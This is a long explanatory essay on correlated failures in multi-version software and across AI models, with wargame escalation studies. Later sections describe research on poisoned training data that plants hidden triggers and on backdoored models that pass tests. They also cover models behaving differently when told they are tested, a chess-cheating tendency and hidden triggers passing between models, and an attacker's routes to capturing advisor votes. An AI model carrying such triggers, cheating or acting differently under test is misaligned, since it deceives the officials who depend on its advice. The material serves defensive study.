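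In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985; published in a journal in 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to determine from between two and 100 radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The program had to check 15 geometric conditions, such as whether three of the points were too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given size, and combine the results by rules supplied with the input. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no outputs, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

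After the students tested their own programs, each program had to pass 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on one million random inputs, generated to match what Boeing engineers considered realistic use, and checked the outputs against a reference program.

The programs were good. Six never failed, the average failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the worst failed on 9 in 1,000. From these individual rates, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input if their failures were independent:

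P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127. The actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reanalysed the results. The standard deviation of the expected number is about 11, so the actual number was about 100 standard deviations above it. A gap of 2.6 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

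Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report that the average program failed about 700 times per million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. Voting therefore removed about 94% of failures. If the programs had failed independently, it would have removed 99.8%, leaving about one failure per million inputs.

That difference is large for a corroboration rule. The trio figures imply that an average pair of programs shared roughly 2% of their failures, or somewhat more. If the two channels in the imaginary warning system shared 2% of their false alarms, an attack would be about 30% likely after two agreeing reports, compared with 90% if the channels were independent.

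### Why separate programmers made matching errors

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to faults in the code. In some cases programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Bishop counts eight faults that appeared in similar form in more than one program, the most widespread in four of the 27.

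Other programs failed together even though their faults looked unrelated and sometimes sat in different parts of the code. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they realised that certain inputs cause trouble at several points in the solution. For example, three radar points that lie almost in a line might cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and another's calculation of a circle. An inspector who compared the two faults would find nothing in common. Two AI advisors could also fail together even though their known weaknesses look different.

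Bishop adds a cause that lies in the task itself. Many of the 15 conditions ask whether *any* group of radar points has some property. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group satisfies the condition. The mistake shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every program. Two programs with independent internal errors will therefore tend to give wrong answers on the same inputs. By Bishop's analysis, this effect could raise joint failures to between 10 and 100 times the independent rate, and the launch task may be close to a worst case. Reporting only "attack" or "no attack" would hide an AI advisor's mistakes in much the same way. Comparing intermediate findings, such as which sensor detected what, would expose more of those mistakes.

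### The critics and the replies

Avizienis and three former students attacked the experiment for years. They said it had measured casual work on a class project, in which students worked alone for one term with no required development method. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed UCLA's own published definition of N-version programming, and that UCLA's experiments had used students too. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional programming experience, yet faults in that participant's program caused failures that were correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

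One such pair proves little about professionals. The Project on Diverse Software, which Bishop describes, is better evidence. Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program for a nuclear reactor, under good quality control. A comparison of the finished programs found no design mistakes. Every remaining fault came from a gap or ambiguity in the specification, and two of those faults appeared in two of the three programs. Better programmers seem to remove coding errors but not the errors that come from shared instructions.

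The critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that those tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. They cited a study of eight other programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

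Another complaint was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas UCLA's latest had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. They had left out algorithms so that programmers could choose their own. UCLA's specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results, which made its programs more alike.

Finally, the critics claimed that their own experiments had found different results, with only one identical pair among 82 faults in six programs. But they had counted matching faults, and different faults can also produce the matching failures that defeat a voter. They had also never tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested for it with 20 programs and rejected independence as well. That result is stronger evidence than any of the replies about method, since it came from a development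 process close to the one the critics recommended.

Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this one application, and that engineers should not rely on reliability figures that assume it. They did not conclude that diversity was useless, though they said it would not be their first choice for making software safer. Supporters on both sides often overstate these conclusions.

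### How much voting helped in other experiments

The measured gains vary widely. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment, run to commercial standards with professional programmers, in which a second program that took over when the first failed a check prevented about 70% of failures. For NASA's 20 programs, Bishop puts the average trio's failure rate at a quarter of a single program's. Knight and Leveson's reply gives figures that imply a thirtyfold gain, but those figures came from a report not yet published, and Bishop cites a later, statistically unbiased estimate. In a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and the avionics firm Rockwell, the average trio was about 13 times better than a single program.

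Averages are a poor guide for a buyer who will own one trio, because trios vary widely in reliability. In the NASA experiment, 60% to 80% of trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but about one in ten cut failures by a fifth or less. Some trios in Knight and Leveson's pool were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Voting works best when most of the programs rarely fail. The Iowa programs did well largely because they were better to begin with. Seven of the 12 had no known faults after the first round of acceptance tests.

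Few of these experiments tested whether spending the same money on one program would have improved safety more. Airbus uses different versions of its flight-control software, but the certification of its aircraft did not depend on this. Boeing decided against using different versions for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations that help engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

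Engineers can also compare separate versions before they are needed and investigate every disagreement, which may suit AI advisors better than voting in a crisis. When the reactor project repeated its tests in this way, it found 31 of 33 known faults. Comparisons of the launch programs found only 18 of 27, partly because the testers used a majority vote and so missed faults when a correct program was outvoted. Staff could run two AI advisors on old exercises and investigate each disagreement without presuming which advisor is right. This would not reveal errors that both advisors share.

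### Making the versions differ on purpose

Separate teams may still think alike, so some projects require them to work differently, a practice known as forced diversity. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this can in theory do better than independence, but there is little experimental support for it. Bishop finds that the choice of programming language has little to do with how many faults the versions share. Using different specifications might help, but the specifications may turn out not to mean the same thing. Salako and Strigini say the experimental evidence on diversity in general is limited and hard to extend to very reliable systems.

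The evidence for varying the input is stronger, at least for some faults. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) presents experiments by Knight and Paul Ammann on the launch programs. When a program failed, they moved each radar point a tiny distance in a random direction and ran the same program again. Some faults affect such a narrow range of inputs that this small change avoids them, while others affect a range billions of times larger. Littlewood and colleagues report that the chance of a second failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

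In records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, two machines running identical software survived 82% of software failures because they were never in quite the same state. This protection did not require a second team to write a separate version. An analyst could do something similar by rewording a question to an AI advisor and checking whether the answer changes. This would reveal an answer that depends on the wording of the question, but it would not reveal that the advisor had relied on a forged document.

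Engineers often go further and give the second system different instruments and a different way of acting. Some Canadian-designed reactors have two computer systems that each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism. Bishop prefers this approach where possible, because programs produced by N-version programming can agree perfectly and all implement the wrong requirement. The argument is sound and also supports dual phenomenology, but it rests on design reasoning rather than a controlled comparison between this approach and the use of separate teams.

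### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs by themselves. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models from several companies, and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test.

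| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million inputs, average program | 700 | 387 |
| Inputs expected to defeat two or more, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs that did | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures per million inputs, average trio | 40 | 131 |

The AI programs did better than the students' programs individually but worse in groups of three. The comparison is rough, because Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random instead of using Boeing's realistic mix. Still, their data suggest that the trios did worse because many of the AI programs failed on the same inputs. They count 121 pairs of programs with exactly the same set of failures, which is possible only if 16 of the 48 programs all shared one set, apparently of 419 inputs. Any trio with two of those 16 programs failed on all of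 these inputs. Among the students' programs, no single fault appeared in more than four.

Many of the AI programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle by calculating the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, they fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the triangle's longest side, so these programs wrongly concluded that the points did not fit. Programs written by different companies' models made this mistake, in all three languages. Within each language, two or more programs failed on 419 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number was between 3 and 24.

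Ron and colleagues emphasise the benefit of voting, which cut average failures by two-thirds. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, not far above the average trio's 131. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ran without a failure. Any one of them alone would therefore have beaten the average mixed trio, although nobody could have known that in advance.

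They also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, although Knight and Leveson had believed that the specification played no part in their result. This ambiguity explains only a small share of the AI programs' failures. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only one task and one program per combination. Newer models may no longer make the circle mistake, but that would not show that their remaining mistakes are independent.

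### What carries over to AI advisors

The finding most likely to apply to AI advice is that separation has to be measured by whether it prevents related errors. Students 3,000 miles apart made related errors, and so did models from competing companies. In both cases, everyone worked from the same document. Two AI advisors given the same badly framed question could also make related errors, so it would make sense for different staff to write the questions.

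The measured rates don't carry over to AI advice in strategic decisions. The launch task has a computable right answer, so the experimenters could tell shared failures from correct agreement. Analysts could do the same for an advisor that labels old radar recordings, but not for one that recommends a blockade. Even valid answers can conflict. In Bishop's example, two trains are approaching a junction and it is equally safe to stop either one, but it is dangerous if two computers make opposite choices and the system mixes their commands.

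*A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes a vote among the NASA programs that gave more weight to those with a better history. The programs had not yet gone through final testing, and some failed more than half the time. The weighted vote beat simple majority voting even though the failures were strongly correlated. However, this remedy requires a record of past performance, which crisis advisors lack.

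The faults in these experiments were also accidental, and the inputs were random. Fewer than one in 2,000 inputs (419 in total) made a third of the AI programs fail, but someone who understood the circle mistake could reliably construct such an input.

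## How often different AI models make the same mistake

When two AI models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, even if different companies made them. The coding agents that made the same mistake about circles are a small example. Researchers have found this tendency in hundreds of models, on exam questions, forecasts and judgments of other models' work.

### Counting shared mistakes

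Good models agree mostly when both are right, so their overall rate of agreement doesn't show how often they make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong option. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

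Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models, mostly through the records of two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Pairs there chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Such a close match may mean that both products run on the same model. Before buying a second AI advisor, a government could compare its wrong answers with those of the first to check whether they might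 be the same model.

More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. On Helm, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that this share would be about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

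(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, so a score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Both studies took much of their data from the Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully separate evidence.

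Goel and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers and found that each grader favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. A grader from Alibaba's Qwen series marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. A second AI advisor that only reviews the first one's assessment would probably tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

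If two advisors are both wrong about whether an attack is under way, they must have given the same answer, because only two answers are possible. For warnings like this, it is therefore not useful to measure how often advisors agree when both are wrong. Researchers instead measure how often their errors fall on the same cases, expressed as a correlation.

### How many advisors the models are worth

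Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured that correlation for forecasts. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent advisors. Spiro gives 1.3, but that is the formula's upper limit for any number of models with that correlation.

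Some of these outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed most likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. A harder problem is that all forecasters are judged against the same outcome. If an event that well-informed people put at 10% happens, every sensible forecaster misses by about 90 percentage points in the same direction, without any shared flaw. The correlation of 0.77 therefore reflects both unpredictable events and flaws the models share. Unpredictability alone doesn't explain it, since the Metaculus crowd's average squared error on the same questions was about half the models', though the crowd may have had more recent news.

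In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task that involves no prediction. For each of 1,000 items, the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was correct 91% of the time. If the models had been independent and just as accurate, their unanimous answers would have been correct 99.99% of the time.

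Three other 2026 papers report similar calculations. Models chose the better of two answers in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and checked labels for online shops in *SynthAVE*. Small models made rough numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

| Study | Task | Votes or estimates | Average error correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
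| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better answer | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

For rare alarms, effective numbers like these overstate what a second advisor adds. If the false alarms of the two channels in the imaginary warning system had a correlation of 0.39, two agreeing reports would make an attack only about 2% likely, instead of 90%. Nobody has shown that a correlation measured on pairs of sentences would hold for rare false alarms. The correlation for false alarms could be much lower, but agreement would be worth little unless it were very low.

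### How often an agreed answer is right

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how often answers are right when models agree, mainly by comparing repeated answers from the same model. Students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. On 77% of the science cases, the largest model gave the same answer at least four times in five, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Asking one model the same question again is therefore a very weak check on its answer.

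The comparison between companies was much smaller, testing GPT-4.1 against three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions for one Claude model, 10 of 14 for another and 6 of 12 for the third. Chance alone would produce a match on 27% to 38% of these questions, so the first two results are clearly above chance, but the third might not be. Ding also reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of all the questions. These counts imply that between a fifth and nearly half of the agreed answers were wrong. The questions were very hard, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it does show that two companies' models can agree and still often be wrong.

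### Why separate companies' models err alike

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a second AI advisor from another company helps. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered wrongly, those from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the leaderboard. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than to those of a smaller Qwen judge.

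The biggest improvement in that fact-checking study came from pairing a model reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one, whichever went first. The study tested only six arrangements, so this may not hold elsewhere. It still suggests that buyers should measure how two advisors' errors differ instead of relying on who made the advisors.

Changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors differ either. Goel and colleagues concluded this after looking at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. However, even models built and trained the same way don't make identical errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in the random seed for their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

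Shared training data is probably the most important cause, though no experiment has isolated it. Developers train their models on large parts of the same public internet and then refine them with human ratings in similar ways. Spiro found a hint that the models learned some of their mistakes from people. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five topics and could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a human analyst who has never consulted an AI system may still share some of its errors.

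Difficult questions could also produce shared errors, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Kohli found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, but measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. Eckhardt and Lee's model concerns difficulty for the programs. Most language models may still answer a question incorrectly when nearly everyone finds it easy, so Kohli's result doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

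Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, then compressed the answers in pairs, because compressing two texts together saves extra space if they share patterns. They subtracted the savings due only to how often each character appeared, then compared the results with the models' shared errors on ten separate tests.

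Models whose writing had fewer patterns in common shared fewer errors on all ten tests, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation between pairs. The most different pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of models chosen this way give better answers. Comparing writing patterns could still be useful for crisis advice, because analysts could apply it to recommendations that nobody can mark right or wrong.

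### Whether models lean the same way in a crisis

Early wargames suggested that language models in general are prone to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such study, in which all five models tested made sudden escalations, some of them nuclear. Newer experiments show larger differences between models, as well as some behaviors they all share.

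In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude escalated steadily, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 was cautious unless it faced a deadline. But each of them used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. In over 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. A leader who had consulted all three would therefore not have been advised to concede anything.

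Time pressure made the models more alike. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Two AI advisors that disagreed in a slow crisis might therefore both recommend escalation in a fast one, when a corroboration rule matters most. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The models were also playing to win against an opponent, which is a different task from advising a real leader.

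*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, each calling for a single decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models had significantly different mixes of answers. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM, but every model chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

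This seems hard to reconcile with Payne's games, where nuclear use was common. Some of the difference is due to the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. With a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, roughly a quarter of games that long would include it. Much of the rest is probably due to an opponent who was also escalating, or to the design of the game.

Two models with different averages could still agree about a particular crisis. Both might choose force in the same few scenarios, with one doing so more often. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and across all models the rate of nuclear choices was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be strategically sensible. They also put the same escalation question to a model five times. All five answers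 matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A second advisor's disagreement might therefore disappear if someone asked the same question again.

In the most recent of these experiments, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was only 21 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models, and civilian deaths on the other three. If an intelligence estimate wrongly predicted an easy victory, most of these models would become more willing to fight, and their agreement would be little extra evidence that the estimate was right.

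All 20 models also became less willing to start a war when Chupilkin told them in one sentence that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7. Two advisors could both look restrained in an exercise but be more aggressive in a real crisis, so their agreement in tests is weak evidence of how they would behave.

These experiments show that models can share a tendency, and that the tendency depends on the deadline, the country and the wording. They did not measure shared mistakes, because none of the scenarios had a correct answer. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Asking one model the same question in two languages might therefore reveal an unstable recommendation just as well as asking a second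 model, though nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

### Faulty answer keys and other weaknesses

Some apparent shared errors are correct answers that were marked wrong because the test's official answer is mistaken. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad or mislabelled questions caused most of the models' apparent errors on most of the older tests it examined. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer tests, including the MMLU-Pro test that Goel and colleagues used, had inherited wrong answers from older ones. One official answer in Ding's sample, which all four models rejected, is probably also wrong.

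Wrong answer keys can also make more accurate models appear to share more errors. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a four-option test have the wrong official answer, and that two models make mistakes independently. If each model is actually right 60% of the time, they will appear to match on about 36% of their joint errors, close to the third expected by chance. If each is right 95% of the time, they will appear to match on about 89%, because most of their remaining "errors" are correct answers to faulty questions. This probably explains part of the trend that Kim and Goel reported, but probably not all of it, since many of their models were far less accurate than 95%. Forecasting studies avoid this problem because they score answers against what actually happened.

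The multiple-choice format also artificially increases agreement between models. Ding found that two GPT-4.1 models chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content, and that shuffling the options lowered their accuracy. Two models with the same bias about answer positions would make some of the same errors on a multiple-choice test, but not when writing a report.

Developers have also since replaced many of the models in these studies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, with newer ones that make fewer mistakes. A pair of newer models may be safer overall even if a larger share of their errors coincide. For example, if two models each err on 30% of questions and half of those errors coincide, both are wrong on 15% of questions. If two newer models each err on 5% and three quarters of those errors coincide, both are wrong on less than 4%. The newer pair is much more reliable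 because each model makes fewer errors, although the second model catches only a quarter of the first one's errors instead of half.

AI models' errors could be more or less correlated in a crisis than on a quiz. Every model taking a quiz reads the same question. In a crisis, two AI advisors might share fewer errors than these studies suggest if they have separate sources, or more if they read the same misleading reports. Exam questions also cover material that people have written about extensively, whereas a new kind of crisis could involve situations that the models' shared training data barely covers.

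### Why mixing models can still improve accuracy

Combining models often improves forecasts despite their shared errors. This is possible because the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. If two models put an event at 20% and 40% and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, an average of 0.10. The combined forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09. Averaging helped slightly even though both models were wrong in the same direction, but the better model alone was more accurate than the average. Averaging guarantees only that the squared error will be no greater than the members' average.

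In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions. The best team mixed four models instead of repeating the strongest one. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others, and leaving it out hurt the team's accuracy far more than leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers chose the team and scored it on the same questions, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), combining forecasts with formulas fitted to the models' error patterns beat each individual model on 94 questions that none could have seen in training. Like the weighted vote among the NASA programs, such formulas need a record of past results.

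Simple averaging or voting does less well. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' football forecasts brought almost no improvement because the forecasts were nearly identical. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The theory in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) predicts this kind of limit, since adding more models can't remove the errors that remain once those errors are shared.

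A corroboration rule benefits less from small differences between advisors than an average does. If one advisor puts the chance of an attack at 95% and another at 80%, an average reflects the difference, but a rule that counts anything above 70% as a report of an attack treats them as agreeing. The second advisor protects the leader only if it stays below the threshold when the first wrongly reports an attack. Studies that score average forecasts over many ordinary questions don't measure how often that happens.

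A different kind of source may add more than another model. In *ForecastGym* (2026), averaging four models' forecasts only matched the best single model. Combining that average equally with the price in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, cut the average squared error from 0.219 to 0.189. The market price alone had an even lower error, 0.176.

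## What happens when an advisor is deliberately compromised

Exercises can reveal an honest advisor's errors, but they may miss a compromised advisor, which may give its only false answer in the crisis that the attacker cares about.

### Why a good record proves little

Testing works well against ordinary error. An advisor that gets 1,000 test cases right in a row probably errs on no more than about 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. But the same record provides almost no evidence against sabotage. Suppose that officials put the chance that an advisor is compromised at 1 in 100, and that a compromised advisor would behave exactly like an honest one until the attack. Each successful exercise is then equally likely whether or not the advisor is compromised, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of compromise after 1,000 exercises is still 1 in 100. Years of agreement with a second advisor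 would leave it unchanged for the same reason.

Sabotage that waits for a signal can go unnoticed in testing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted hidden triggers in language models and found that the models behaved normally whenever the trigger was absent. Some of the poisoned models also scored about as well on standard tests as clean ones. An exercise could expose such a model only by including the trigger, which the defenders don't know. Exercises are also less reliable if a model can recognise them, because it may then behave differently. The models in Chupilkin's war experiment became much less willing to fight when told in a single sentence that they were being tested.

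### Three advisors from three makers

Suppose a government buys one AI advisor from each of three companies, A, B and C, and lets the leader act if any two advisors report an attack. Company A built its own model, while B and C each adapted the same freely available one. The advisors from A and B run on computers rented from the same cloud provider, and C's runs on government machines. A's advisor receives the infrared data, and the other two receive the radar data. All three models were trained partly on data from the public web, and all three search the same intelligence database. One analyst writes the questions for all three advisors and summarises their answers for the leader.

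| What the attacker captures | Advisors affected | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| One company's finished model | That company's | 1 |
| Infrared feed | A | 1 |
| Radar feed | B and C | 2 |
| Ancestor model | B and C | Up to 2 |
| Cloud host | A and B | 2 |
| Intelligence database | All | Up to 3 |
| Public training data | All | Up to 3 |
| Analyst | All | 3 |

Two votes are enough to force or block an action, so an attacker could decide the outcome by compromising any one of six of the eight targets. The government has three suppliers and a voting rule meant to withstand one compromised advisor, but the rule protects it only if the attacker picks one of the first two targets.

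Some of these votes are more certain than others. An intruder who controls the cloud host can rewrite an answer after the model has produced it, and a corrupt analyst can misreport all three answers. A forged report in the database affects a model's answer only if the model accepts it, and some models may have other evidence against it. A flaw in the ancestor model may fade as B and C train their versions further.

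The attacker can choose the easiest target that yields two votes, so separating most of the layers may achieve little. Even if the government moved B to another host and gave C a different ancestor, an attacker could still forge a document in the database. Adding a fourth advisor that read the same database would mean the forgery could sway four votes instead of three. The easiest improvement is probably to replace the single analyst with a separate route from each advisor to the leader's staff. Splitting the database is much harder when only one agency has the original intelligence.

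### Poisoned training data

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), while 100 were not enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

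In the three-advisor example, a company can't count on the size of its training data to protect its model from poisoning. If all three companies collected the same poisoned pages, all three models might learn the same trigger. Nobody has shown this happening with real competitors, which filter their data differently.

The planted behaviour was also crude. Most of the models produced gibberish when they encountered the trigger, which a leader would notice and discard, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as low-stakes. An advisor that quietly understated one country's military preparations would be far more dangerous, but the study doesn't show whether 250 documents could produce that. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the planted behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers survive the safety training that companies carry out before release,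 and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

A trigger does nothing until an advisor reads it. To gain three votes at the right moment, an attacker would have to poison the training data and later show the trigger to all three models, which they could do through the shared database. Giving the advisors separate sources would therefore help even if they had all learned from the same poisoned pages.

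### Traits that pass between related models

Companies often train one model on text that another has written, so one advisor can influence another in a less obvious way. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Owls*, a model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This happened when both models came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

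Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden triggers can pass between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. Their first model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A second model, trained only on numbers the first one generated, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. In another experiment, a tendency to cheat at chess passed between models, and the second model tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before the training. Anyone who read the training data would have found only numbers. If company C trained its advisor on text from a compromised related model, the advisor could inherit part of the hidden behaviour without any visible sign.

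Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained a whole model instead of adding a small set of adjustments to it. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions changed between training and use. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect by retraining a whole model, though a very small one.

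Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models with different starting points, training data, sizes and designs, but it was much weaker. When a trait did pass between identical models in one family, it typically raised the chance of the favoured answer by 35 percentage points, whereas the typical rise between models of different designs was about 2.5 points. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which tested three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, reports no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues cite two further studies in which preferences crossed between families through ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

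Choosing advisors with different ancestors therefore looks like good but incomplete protection against this kind of spread. It is more useful here than against accidental errors, which models from different companies often share. A buyer would need each company to disclose which model its advisor was built from and which models wrote the training data.

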